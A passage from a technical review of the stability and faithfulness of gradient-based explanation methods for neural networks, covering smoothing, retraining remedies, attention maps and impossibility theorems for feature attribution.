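| LRP | 10% | 25% | 75% |

Chance accounts for some of the increase in the tolerant scores. Allowing 3 pixels in each direction puts a window of 49 pixels around each top pixel. If the top 1,000 pixels were scattered at random over a 227 × 227 image, their windows would cover about 61% of it, so two unrelated maps would score about 61%. Real top pixels tend to cluster, which lowers the chance level for the middle column. Spreading the pixels out reduces the overlap between windows and raises the chance level above 61%, so the last column is hard to interpret without a comparison between unrelated maps.

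Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps for flower photographs, one from the original image and one from an altered copy. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with the tolerant score and 30% with exact overlap. However, they counted an answer for the tolerant score if the participant found the maps the same, found them different but both relatable to the image, or preferred the map from the altered copy. Many of those answers may therefore have come from participants who found both maps plausible but not alike.

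Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, make the opposite criticism, that scores based on the distance between two attributions can miss changes that matter. Suppose three features have attributions of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Changing them to 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01 gives a distance of only 0.014 but puts a different feature first. Changing them to 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 gives a distance of 0.42 but leaves the order the same. In one of the paper's image examples, the altered map closer to the original had 36% of its top 50 features in common with it, while the more distant map had 92%. Chen and colleagues propose measuring how consistently the top features stay ahead of the others as the input moves towards nearby inputs.

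The two criticisms apply to different users. If someone uses a heatmap to see which part of a photograph mattered, a two-pixel shift in the highlights makes little difference. But someone reading the top three reasons for a refused loan needs those reasons to stay the same, because neighbouring entries in a table of data aren't necessarily related.

Some of the measured instability may come from randomness in the explanation method rather than from the change of input. LIME draws random masks, so two runs on the same input can give different attributions. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) studies how this randomness affects attributions and works out up to what position the feature ranking can be trusted.

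### Which inputs should get the same explanation?

Stability tests usually assume that inputs that look alike should have similar explanations. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the network may process such inputs quite differently. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about 50% of the noisy copies of an image when the random noise was up to 0.05 per pixel value, and 85% when it was up to 0.06, although the copies still looked similar. If the network's prediction changes, a good explanation should change too.

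They therefore measure stability only over images that are close to the original, have the same predicted class and have a similar logit for that class. A separate network generates these images, and the score is the average distance between their attributions and the original's. They tested the measure on well-trained and poorly trained networks for three datasets. An existing sensitivity measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the two kinds of network. On CIFAR-10, for example, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the poorly trained one. Their measure gave the same ranking for both, which they take as a sign that it reflects the explanation method and not the network.

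A constant order of methods across networks could have a simpler cause. The measure uses raw distances, so a method that produces small numbers will look stable with any network. Kiourti and colleagues also set a loose condition on the logit. They allowed differences of up to 5 in their examples, and a change of 5 in one logit can multiply the odds of a class by 148. Even a strict condition would not ensure that the network processes two images the same way, because Dombrowski and colleagues produced the maps they chose while keeping all the outputs almost constant.

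Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by removing random groups of features and correlating the change in output with the sum of those features' attributions. They ask whether greater stability leads to lower fidelity. The test may partly explain the low score, because SmoothGrad computes average slopes, while removing features measures their contributions to the output.

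In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) apply a simpler filter. They compare the explanations of an image before and after a change only if the most likely class stays the same. Their benchmark, FASS, covers four explanation methods, four networks and about 70,000 images from three datasets. It rotates the images by 15 degrees, shifts them by 20 pixels, brightens them, adds noise or compresses them. On average, the predicted class stayed the same in 34.5% of cases after adding noise and 30.9% after rotation, but in 1% or fewer after each of the other three changes. Without the filter, most comparisons would therefore have been between explanations of different predictions.

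These survival rates are a poor guide to networks in ordinary use, because the networks were trained to classify ImageNet and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not train them further for the other two datasets. The figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives an average survival rate of 63.3% for ImageNet, but even the highest rates it reports for the five changes average 41%. The case for filtering does not depend on the exact rates. When a change of input alters the prediction, the explanation may differ because it explains a different prediction, not because it is unstable.

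FASS scores the pairs that passed the filter by combining structural similarity (how alike two maps are patch by patch), rank correlation, and the share of values in either map's top 100 that are in both. The table gives the ImageNet results. GradientSHAP is related to Integrated Gradients but uses random sampling.

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | Combined score |
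|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The rank correlations here use the usual scale from −1 to 1. FASS converts them to a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging, so unrelated rankings still score 0.5 on that component. This makes the combined scores of the lower three methods look better than their rank correlations justify.

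Grad-CAM ranked first on all three datasets, but its maps are the coarsest. Each starts as a 7 × 7 grid of cells 32 pixels wide, so it cannot show small movements in detail. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this coarseness makes the maps less sensitive to local changes. They also found explanations less stable under rotation and shifting than under noise, brightening or compression. However, they compared the maps pixel by pixel without first undoing the movement, so even a perfect explanation, which would rotate with the object, would get a lower FASS score.

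### A faulty explanation or an unstable network?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability they found to the network rather than to the explanation methods. The plain gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity to tiny changes both before and after the image is altered. If the two maps differ, the network's slopes differ between the two images because of the curvature covered earlier.

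A doctor who sees part of a scan highlighted will probably take it as the reason for the diagnosis, and may even use it to decide where to take a biopsy. If an almost identical scan with the same diagnosis highlights a different part, at least one of the two explanations has misled the doctor. On this view, the explanation is faulty even if every slope in it is correct.

Which view is right depends on the neighbourhood the explanation is meant to cover. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) outputs 0.99 at x = 0.99 and 1 at x = 1.01, but its slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the second. Both slopes are exact for changes smaller than 0.01, but neither is reliable for changes of around 0.5. The slope of 0 at x = 1.01 implies that lowering x by 0.5 will have no effect, but the output falls by 0.49. If the slopes are averaged over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, they become 0.51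 and 0.49, so the two inputs should have almost the same explanation over that neighbourhood.

The same reasoning applies to any network. When two inputs are much closer together than the size of the neighbourhood, their neighbourhoods are nearly the same, so two linear functions that make very different predictions there cannot both be accurate. They can both be accurate if the neighbourhood is smaller than the distance between the inputs.

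Some instability comes from the explanation method rather than the network. The two networks of Kindermans and colleagues do the same calculation, so any difference between their maps comes from the method and its baseline. Repeated runs of LIME also differ even when the network and the input stay the same. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the method. They compared maps of 2,430 chest X-rays before and after further training, using only images that all three of their networks classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, the highlighted regions overlapped by 0.78 for InceptionV3 and 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, another variant, DenseNet201 had the higher overlap, at 0.69 compared with 0.64 for InceptionV3.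 Their experiment changed the networks' weights rather than the images, so it is only indirect evidence about small changes of input.

The two readings call for different remedies. A user who wants to know how the network reacts to minute changes can accept an unstable gradient as correct, but should not apply it to other images, even similar-looking ones. A steadier explanation method would only hide the network's sensitivity, and reducing that sensitivity requires a different network or further training. A user who wants to know what a prediction depends on should reject the unstable map and look for a method that is accurate over larger changes, though the network may be adequate for that user's purpose.

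How far an explanation can be trusted also depends on who supplies the input. A hospital that explains its own scans mainly has to worry about random noise, so it can put some trust in the broad regions of a map. A company that explains images sent in by its customers also has to allow for deliberate changes, because a customer may have altered the image so that the map highlights whatever suits them, even if the gradient is exact.

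## Do smoothing and retraining make gradient explanations more reliable?

Smoothing a network's gradient explanations makes them more stable without changing the network, but the smoothed explanations may no longer describe that network. Training a network whose gradients change more slowly also makes explanations more stable.

### Smoothing the explanation

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing, which requires less computation. This method keeps the trained weights, replaces every ReLU with a softplus that has a small β, and computes the explanation from the altered network. The original ReLU network still makes the predictions. They found that a β of about 1 worked well.

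They prove that the two methods coincide for a network with a single ReLU. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so its average slope over noisy copies of the input is the share of copies that turn it on. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve close to the Gaussian, this share is exactly the slope of a softplus:

average slope of ReLU around x = 1/(1 + exp(−βx)) = slope of softplus at x

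The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.8/β, so a smaller β means a wider neighbourhood. For the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, replacing the ReLU with a softplus with β = 1 changes the slope from 0 to 0.27. Averaging the original slopes over logistic noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 gives the same 0.27.

If the ReLU acts on w·x instead of x, the matching noise has a standard deviation of 1.8/(β × length of w). Units with weight vectors of different lengths therefore correspond to different amounts of noise, even with the same β. No such theorem exists for deeper networks, and Dombrowski and colleagues report only that the two methods produce visually similar maps.

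They tested β-smoothing and SmoothGrad on the images they had altered to produce a chosen map. As they lowered β or raised the noise level, the maps moved back towards the originals. They then tried to manipulate the smoothed explanations themselves by altering the images. In most of 100 attempts, the resulting map resembled the chosen one less than it did without smoothing, so smoothing makes manipulation harder but not impossible. The two methods gave similar protection, but β-smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50 of each.

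### Weight decay, softplus and a Hessian penalty

A year later, Dombrowski and colleagues changed the training instead. Their bound on the Hessian grows with the weights and with β, so they propose weight decay and using softplus from the start of training. They also propose adding a penalty on the size of the Hessian to the training loss.

Computing the whole Hessian takes a backward pass for every input value, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. They therefore estimate its size using a vector v of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1:

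average of (length of Hv)² = sum of the squared entries of H

Two backward passes are enough to compute Hv for one random v.

The experiment used small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the average correlation between their gradient maps before and after Gaussian noise was added to the images. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the range of pixel values. The softplus networks in the table had no weight decay.

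| Training | Correlation between maps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no remedy | 0.32 | 85.8% |
| ReLU, weight decay of 0.0005 | 0.45 | 88.6% |
| ReLU, weight decay of 0.005 | 0.62 | 86.1% |
| ReLU, weight decay of 0.01 | 0.64 | 81.4% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.34 | 85.6% |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.61 | 85.6% |
| Softplus, β = 10, Hessian penalty of 10⁻⁶ | 0.73 | 85.7% |
| Softplus, β = 10, Hessian penalty of 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 85.6% |
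| Softplus, β = 10, Hessian penalty of 10⁻³ | 0.94 | 82.4% |

All three remedies made the maps more stable, and each had a range of settings that barely reduced accuracy. The Hessian penalty helped most. Dombrowski and colleagues recommend combining all three, but a network with weight decay of 0.0005, β = 10 and a penalty of 10⁻⁶ scored 0.73, the same as with that penalty and no weight decay. At these settings, weight decay improved accuracy rather than stability; no network trained without it exceeded 86.5% accuracy.

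The aim was to prevent manipulation, but this experiment used random noise. The scores therefore measure how stable the maps are under noise, not how well the retrained networks resist changes chosen to alter the map.

### Low-curvature networks and adversarial training

Srinivas and colleagues reduce curvature without computing second derivatives. Each activation layer in their low-curvature networks has its own learned β, and training penalises large values. They also divide the weights of each convolutional or fully connected layer by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, which limits that factor to 1. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, have a learned limit on the stretch, and training penalises this limit too.

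Ordinary softplus works badly in a deep network when β is small because its output drifts upwards when it is applied repeatedly. For an input of 0, applying it once gives ln(2)/β, and applying it n times gives ln(n + 1)/β. Srinivas and colleagues subtract ln(2)/β from the function so that an input of 0 gives an output of 0. As β approaches zero, this centred softplus approaches the line x/2.

They compared these networks with several alternatives on CIFAR-100, using versions of ResNet-18 throughout. A gradient penalty discourages large gradients of the loss. CURE penalises curvature, which it estimates by comparing gradients at nearby inputs. Adversarial training teaches the network to correctly classify images that have been altered to make it misclassify them.

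| Training | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 70 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 70 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 89 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 25 | 77.3% | 350 |
| CURE | 116 | 76.5% | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 77.0% | 500 |

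Softplus with weight decay, the remedy from Dombrowski and colleagues, reduced curvature as much as the low-curvature design did and added no training time. The low-curvature design was most useful when combined with a gradient penalty. Together, they reduced curvature by a factor of almost 11 and made the gradients about ten times as stable under random noise. Adversarial training took five times as long as standard training and left curvature more than twice as high as the combination did.

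A gradient penalty lowers curvature because part of the loss's Hessian is a product of the logits' gradients and shrinks as they do. The experiments did not include networks with self-attention, such as transformers.

### Can a larger learning rate do the same job?

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) proposes a remedy that needs neither a penalty nor a new activation function. Stochastic gradient descent, a standard training procedure, repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η controls the length of these moves, and the proposal is to make it almost as large as training can tolerate. The argument has three steps:

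1. A large learning rate rules out sharp minima. Suppose the loss has curvature h in one weight near a minimum. Each move multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, which brings it closer only if h is below 2/η. With η = 0.005, training can settle where the curvature is as high as 400, but with η = 0.5 the limit is 4. Earlier work extends this limit to the sum of the curvatures over all weights.
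2. A network that is insensitive to its weights is also insensitive to its input. The first layer multiplies weights by inputs. For a single unit that computes w·x, the gradient with respect to the weights is x and the gradient with respect to the input is w. The squared length of the first is therefore |x|²/|w|² times that of the second. In a full network, this becomes an inequality with a factor c, which adds up similar ratios over all the layers.
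3. Small input gradients limit input curvature. The paper explains log-probabilities, and for a confident prediction their Hessian consists almost entirely of products of the logits' gradients.

Together, the steps give an approximate upper limit:

highest curvature with respect to the input ≤ 2/(ηc)

The result assumes that training is stable and close to convergence, that the loss has continuous second derivatives, and that c does not fall as the learning rate rises. An experiment with a small network trained on MNIST gives some support to the first and third assumptions, because c rose with the learning rate and the explanations became more stable well before convergence. The assumption about second derivatives is doubtful for ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at the borders between linear regions.

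A lower limit also doesn't guarantee lower curvature. If the limit falls from 400 to 4 while the distance below it shrinks from 399 to 1, the curvature rises from 1 to 3. The proof relies on this distance shrinking as the learning rate grows, which by itself would raise the curvature. The argument makes the effect plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for large learning rates depends on the experiments.

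Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines them using attention. The researchers raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 for ResNet-50 and from 0.001 to 0.1 for ViT-B/16. They raised it only to 0.01 in ViT-B/16's final classification layer, because a single high rate for the whole network made training unstable.

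To measure sensitivity, they searched for the small change to each image that would most alter the direction of its gradient. They scaled the original and altered images' gradients to length 1 and measured the distance between them, which can range from 0 to 2. The table shows averages over 500 images. For smooth activations, ResNet-50 used softplus and ViT-B/16 used GELU, which is common in transformers. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

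| Training | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| High learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 78% | 0.08 | 68% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.30 | 79% | 0.10 | 66% |
| Smooth activation from the start | 0.10 | 75% | 0.07 | 63% |
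| Smooth activation added after training | 0.00 | 10% | 0.06 | 59% |

The high learning rate matched the gradient penalty in stability and came within one percentage point of its accuracy. The gradient penalty took about four times as long to train. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation also require more computation than standard training, because they make extra passes through the network at every step.

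The advantage over ordinary practice may be smaller than it appears in the first two rows. The higher learning rate also raised accuracy by six points, so someone tuning for accuracy alone might have chosen it anyway. Srinivas and colleagues started their standard ResNet-18 at a rate of 0.1, 20 times the low rate here, although the best rate also depends on the network and the data.

The sensitivity scores also have a problem. The ResNet-50 trained at the high rate scored 0.15 in a separate test with random changes, but only 0.10 under deliberately chosen changes. The random score cannot be higher if both tests cover the same neighbourhood and the search finds the worst change in it. The search took only ten steps of 0.01 in a neighbourhood of radius 1, so it may have explored only a small part of it. The random test still favours the high rate, but by less, with the score falling from 0.23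 to 0.15, compared with 0.61 to 0.10 under deliberately chosen changes.

Results on smaller datasets were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of a ResNet-18 from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training lowered it to 0.18 and training with softplus from the start lowered it to 0.08. The gradient penalty raised it to 0.57. On STL-10, which has fewer labelled images, the high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of a small vision transformer only from 0.69 to 0.65. The theory does not cover training procedures that adjust the learning rate separately for each weight.

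### Why the gain often misses attention maps

People often explain transformers with attention maps, which display the attention weights. The softmax in standard attention makes these weights positive and makes them sum to one. The map can change only slightly if the weights must stay almost even, but if they can concentrate on a few patches, a change to the image can shift that concentration to other patches.

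Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour prove an upper limit on how much an attention map can change. The limit is lower when the map's lowest possible entropy, a measure of how evenly its weights are spread, is higher. Higher learning rates make the gradients more stable, but they also lower the entropy, which allows larger changes in the attention map. In ViT-B/16, the sensitivity of the last layer's attention map stayed at 0.14 with the high learning rate, but the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the maps of all layers, rose from 0.12 to 0.35.

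The failure is common but not universal. In a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the high rate lowered the sensitivity of the last layer's map from 0.91 to almost zero.

The high rate also helped ViT-B/16 when softmax was replaced with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one. The last layer's sensitivity fell from 0.47 to 0.33, and attention rollout's fell from 0.29 to 0.17. But 0.33 is still more than twice the 0.14 of ordinary softmax attention. The improvement also depended on using GELU inside the attention layers, and the modified network cannot reuse weights trained with softmax.

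### Which function does a smoothed explanation describe?

The main objection to smoothing is that it explains a smoother function than the network that makes the predictions. The objection applies to both SmoothGrad and β-smoothing, but is much more serious for β-smoothing.

SmoothGrad computes the deployed network's gradient at each noisy copy of the input. Averaging these gradients gives the gradient of the network's average output over the noise, so the result correctly describes the network's average behaviour in that neighbourhood. β-smoothing uses a different network, which may not resemble an average of the original. In the ResNet-50 experiment, adding softplus after training reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. The upward drift of softplus through many layers may have contributed to this drop. The softplus network's gradient was almost perfectly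 stable, but it explained a classifier that no longer worked. Anyone who uses β-smoothing should therefore check that the softplus network still makes the same predictions as the original.

Even a correct average of the slope is wrong for very small changes in the input. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a slope of 0 at x = 1.01, but smoothing with β = 1 raises it to 0.50.

| Change in x | True change in output | Prediction from plain slope | Prediction from smoothed slope |
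|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | 0 | 0 | −0.0025 |
| −0.5 | −0.49 | 0 | −0.25 |
| +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |

The plain slope is exact for the tiny change. For the two larger changes taken together, smoothing reduces the mean squared error from 0.12 to 0.06. It does this by spreading the error over both directions, which makes the prediction for an increase worse, so whether smoothing improves accuracy depends on which changes the user cares about.

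### Simplicity against faithfulness

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to measure what an explanation loses when it is smoothed. They break an explanation map into waves, from gradual changes in brightness across the map to rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. The map's expected frequency is the average frequency of these waves, weighted by their strength. It is high for a grainy map and low for a smooth one.

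They treat an explanation as faithful if it is close to the deployed network's own gradient. Their explanation gap is the squared distance between that gradient and the gradient of the smoother function behind the explanation, summed over the data. In practice, they measure how much the explanation's expected frequency differs from the plain gradient's, because most explanation methods never construct the smoother function.

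The table gives their results for a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, first with ReLU and then with softplus throughout training. All values are multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus (β = 0.9): expected frequency | Softplus (β = 0.9): gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
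| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

Smoothing the ReLU network's explanation made it simpler but introduced a gap. Training with softplus made the plain gradient simpler still, with no gap, because the smooth network also makes the predictions. Mehrpanah and colleagues found the same relation between β and expected frequency on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their theory, they attribute it to the sharp transitions that ReLUs create, which appear as grain in the gradient of an image classifier. On networks already trained on ImageNet, SmoothGrad's gap was much smaller, at 0.017 for ResNet-50 and 0.001 for ViT-B/16.

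The practical measure of the gap ignores where the highlights are, so a small gap is weak evidence that two explanations agree. Moving every highlight from the dog to the opposite corner of the photograph could leave the expected frequency, and hence the gap, unchanged. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but it is a drawback for a user who wants to know which object mattered.

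The gap measures an explanation's distance from the plain gradient, so the plain gradient has a gap of zero even where it wrongly predicts the effect of removing a feature. Faithfulness in the wider sense concerns how the network's output changes when features change. A SmoothGrad map with a large gap could therefore predict the effect of moderate noise better than the plain gradient does.

### More stable does not mean more faithful

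Most experiments on smoothing and retraining compare one map with another, rather than with the network's response to altered pixels, so a method can do well in them for the wrong reason. In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, before any retraining, the correlation between maps with and without noise was 0.78 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 for the plain gradient. Yet according to earlier theoretical work, guided backpropagation's attributions do not depend on the model.

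Retraining is more likely than smoothing to improve accuracy as well as stability, because lower curvature reduces the error of the linear approximation itself. Suppose the Hessian is constant and the input moves along the gradient. With the standard ResNet-18's normalised curvature of 271, the error is guaranteed to stay below 10% of the predicted change only for steps up to 0.0007. Lowering the curvature to 25 raises the limit to 0.008. This helps with questions about tiny changes, but changing a single colour value of one pixel from its maximum to zero is a step of 1, over 100 times the higher limit.

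Retraining also replaces the network that needed explaining. If the new network's gradient maps are more stable, that may be a good reason to deploy it, but those maps do little to explain a decision the old network has already made.

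## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

The experiments so far found failures in particular networks. Four theoretical results, published between 2022 and 2026, show that certain failures must occur whenever certain conditions hold. The conditions and the kind of failure differ from result to result.

### No explanation is accurate everywhere

Han and colleagues, who describe eight attribution methods as linear fits over different neighbourhoods, also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. The theorem applies to a network f, a class of simple functions (here, linear ones) and a valid loss. Each linear function has a largest error in approximating f over the input space. Let d be the smallest of these largest errors. If an explanation is accurate on one neighbourhood, its largest error on some other neighbourhood is at least d.

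The proof takes three steps:

1. Find the input z, anywhere in the input space, at which the explanation has its largest error.
2. Take the straight line from the explained input x to z as the new neighbourhood.
3. The explanation's largest error on this line is its largest error anywhere, which cannot be smaller than d.

For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. For inputs from 0 to 2, the best single line is 0.25 + 0.5x, which has a maximum error of 0.25, so d = 0.25. The gradient explanation at x = 2 is the constant 1, which is exact between 1 and 2 but wrong by 1 at x = 0.

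The proof never uses the premise that the explanation is accurate on the first neighbourhood, so the theorem doesn't show a trade-off between accuracy there and accuracy elsewhere. The new neighbourhood may also include inputs very far from the original, so an explanation can still be accurate for every change that a user cares about. If the network is itself linear, d is zero and the theorem holds trivially. The theorem supports little more than Han and colleagues' conclusion that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

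They illustrate it with their networks for life expectancy and credit. For 100 test inputs, they took the features that each method ranked lowest, altered them and measured how much the prediction changed. A good method should pick features that have little effect on the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the alteration set features to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added Gaussian noise.

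The same reversal would appear in a purely linear model, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear model's output by the feature's weight times its value, but adding noise changes it by the weight times the noise. The experiment shows that the choice of test can decide which method scores better, but this can happen even when the model has no curvature.

### When does a gradient tell the user anything?

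*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) studies what a person can conclude from an explanation if they already know something about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree with at most three levels. The paper represents this knowledge as a set of functions, any of which might be the model. The prediction at x rules out every function with a different output there, and the explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have a different explanation.

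Under this definition, an explanation of the prediction at x is informative if it also narrows down the model's predictions on other inputs. Before the explanation is given, any function that fits the prediction at x could be the model, and these functions give various combinations of outputs on a random sample of n inputs. The explanation is informative if it has a probability above zero of ruling out at least one of these combinations, and uninformative otherwise.

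Ruling out some functions does not make an explanation informative. The gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, because its output is constant between steps. A gradient of zero at x rules out trees that have a step exactly there, but moving that step slightly to one side gives a tree with the same predictions on the whole sample. Faithfulness isn't enough either, because an explanation that just repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but adds nothing to it.

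The table shows when gradients are informative, assuming that the input space is closed and bounded and that data can fall anywhere in it. The first two rows come from a preliminary result and the others from Theorem 5.2 of the paper.

| What the user knows about the model | Is its gradient informative? |
|---|---|
| It is linear, with a limit on its coefficients | Yes |
| It is differentiable and stays within a small distance of such a linear function | No |
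| It is differentiable | No |
| Its gradient is continuous and shorter than a known limit | No |
| Its gradient is also unable to change faster than a known rate | Yes |
| It is a polynomial | No |
| It is a polynomial with known limits on its degree and coefficients | Yes |

The second row may be surprising, since a function that stays close to a straight line seems easy to explain. But consider

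f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(10,000x)

The sine term never moves the output by more than 0.01, so on a graph f looks like the line x. Its slope is 1 + 100 × cos(10,000x), which is 101 at x = 0. The linear approximation at zero therefore predicts an output of 101 at x = 1, where the true output is 0.997. Two predictions would have told the user far more than the gradient, because f(1) − f(0) is within 0.02 of the underlying line's slope. (Srinivas and Fleuret used the same kind of wave to change the gradient of a loss.)

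The proof for differentiable functions uses the fact that a random sample almost never contains x, so some small ball around x contains no sample points. Given any function that agrees with the prediction at x, we can change it inside the ball so that it has the required gradient at x, and join the changed part smoothly to the rest. This leaves the outputs on the sample the same, so knowing the gradient doesn't rule out any possible outputs there.

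A limit on the gradient's length doesn't prevent this, even though a steep join could exceed the limit. Günther and colleagues avoid a steep join by adding a tiny sine wave that fades out before the edge of the ball. If the wave's frequency rises as its height falls in proportion, its slope at x stays fixed even as the height approaches zero. The slope of 101 would therefore be uninformative even if we knew that no slope of f exceeds 200.

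A limit on how fast the gradient changes does prevent it. By the earlier error bound, if the slope in some direction is m and changes by at most β per unit of distance, a step of length s in that direction raises the output by at least

ms − βs²/2

If m = 2 and β = 4, every step shorter than 1 must raise the output above its value at x. Before learning the gradient, the user could not have ruled out a decrease.

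However, an explanation counts as "informative" even if it restricts the function only on a tiny region. The slope of the wavy function can change by up to 1,000,000 per unit of distance. A user who knows this limit can conclude from the slope of 101 that any step up to 0.0002 raises the output. This makes the gradient informative, but it is useless for a step of 0.1. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

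For the classes marked "No", the gradients at any finite number of inputs are still uninformative, because the function can change within a separate tiny ball around each input.

Shapley values depend on more of the input space than gradients do, but for decision trees they can be similarly uninformative. Günther and colleagues study the common version that averages over absent features without conditioning on those present. These values depend only on the prediction at x, the model's average output, and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. When the features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore produce any outputs on the sample and still have the given Shapley values at x. The values become informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth.

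### Complete and linear methods can be no better than guessing

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) ask whether an attribution can be used to answer a given question about the model. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete (the attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline) and linear (the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of the attributions for each function). Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

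The theorem does not cover plain gradients because they are not complete. For x₁ × x₂ at (3, 2), with a baseline of zero, the slopes sum to 5 while the output is 6. Gradient × Input and Occlusion are not complete in general either, since each method's attributions for the same input sum to 12.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. A user who ignores the model and answers "raise" with probability q is right with probability q when the output would rise and 1 − q when it would fall, so the two rates always sum to 1. The theorem applies to moderately rich model classes, which easily include neural networks. For such a class, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee that the two rates sum to more than 1.

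The idea of the proof is visible in two functions of one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both functions. Any rule for reading the attribution must therefore give the same answer for both, even though a small increase in x raises one output and lowers the other. Linearity extends the argument to many features. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, Integrated Gradients attributes to each feature its function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. SHAP instead subtracts the function's average over the data, which we can adjust by changing the function far from the input.

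The attribution of 1 correctly measures contribution in both cases, because each output would fall by 1 if x went to 0. The theorem shows that this number cannot also measure sensitivity. This result is a stronger objection than the no free lunch theorem, because the user states the question first and still cannot answer it from the attribution. In the proof of the no free lunch theorem, the neighbourhood is chosen after the explanation is known.

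The plain gradient does distinguish the two functions, whose slopes are 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients succeed at this kind of local task if the changes to the input are small enough. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' result, because the sign of a nonzero slope is right for a small enough change, but a user who doesn't know how fast the slope can vary doesn't know how small the change has to be.

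Bilodeau and colleagues also consider two practical tasks: finding features that a model relies on but shouldn't, and telling people what they could change to get a different decision. For a clearly stated task, they recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can work better than many attribution methods that are more complicated. In the example, running the model once at x = 1.1 is enough to answer the question.

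### How much data does an outside auditor need?

A refused loan applicant usually cannot run the bank's model on altered inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether outsiders could check a company's explanations by pooling the ones they receive. Their auditor sees a random sample of inputs, with the model's decision and the explanation for each, but cannot choose inputs to test. Each explanation is again a region paired with a simple classifier.

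The auditor first sets an error threshold, which must be below one third for the main theorem to apply. The aim is to estimate the share of inputs whose explanations are wrong on more than that fraction of the data in their regions. The difficulty depends on λ, the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region contains. If ε is the larger of the two tolerances allowed in the estimate, the theorem says that

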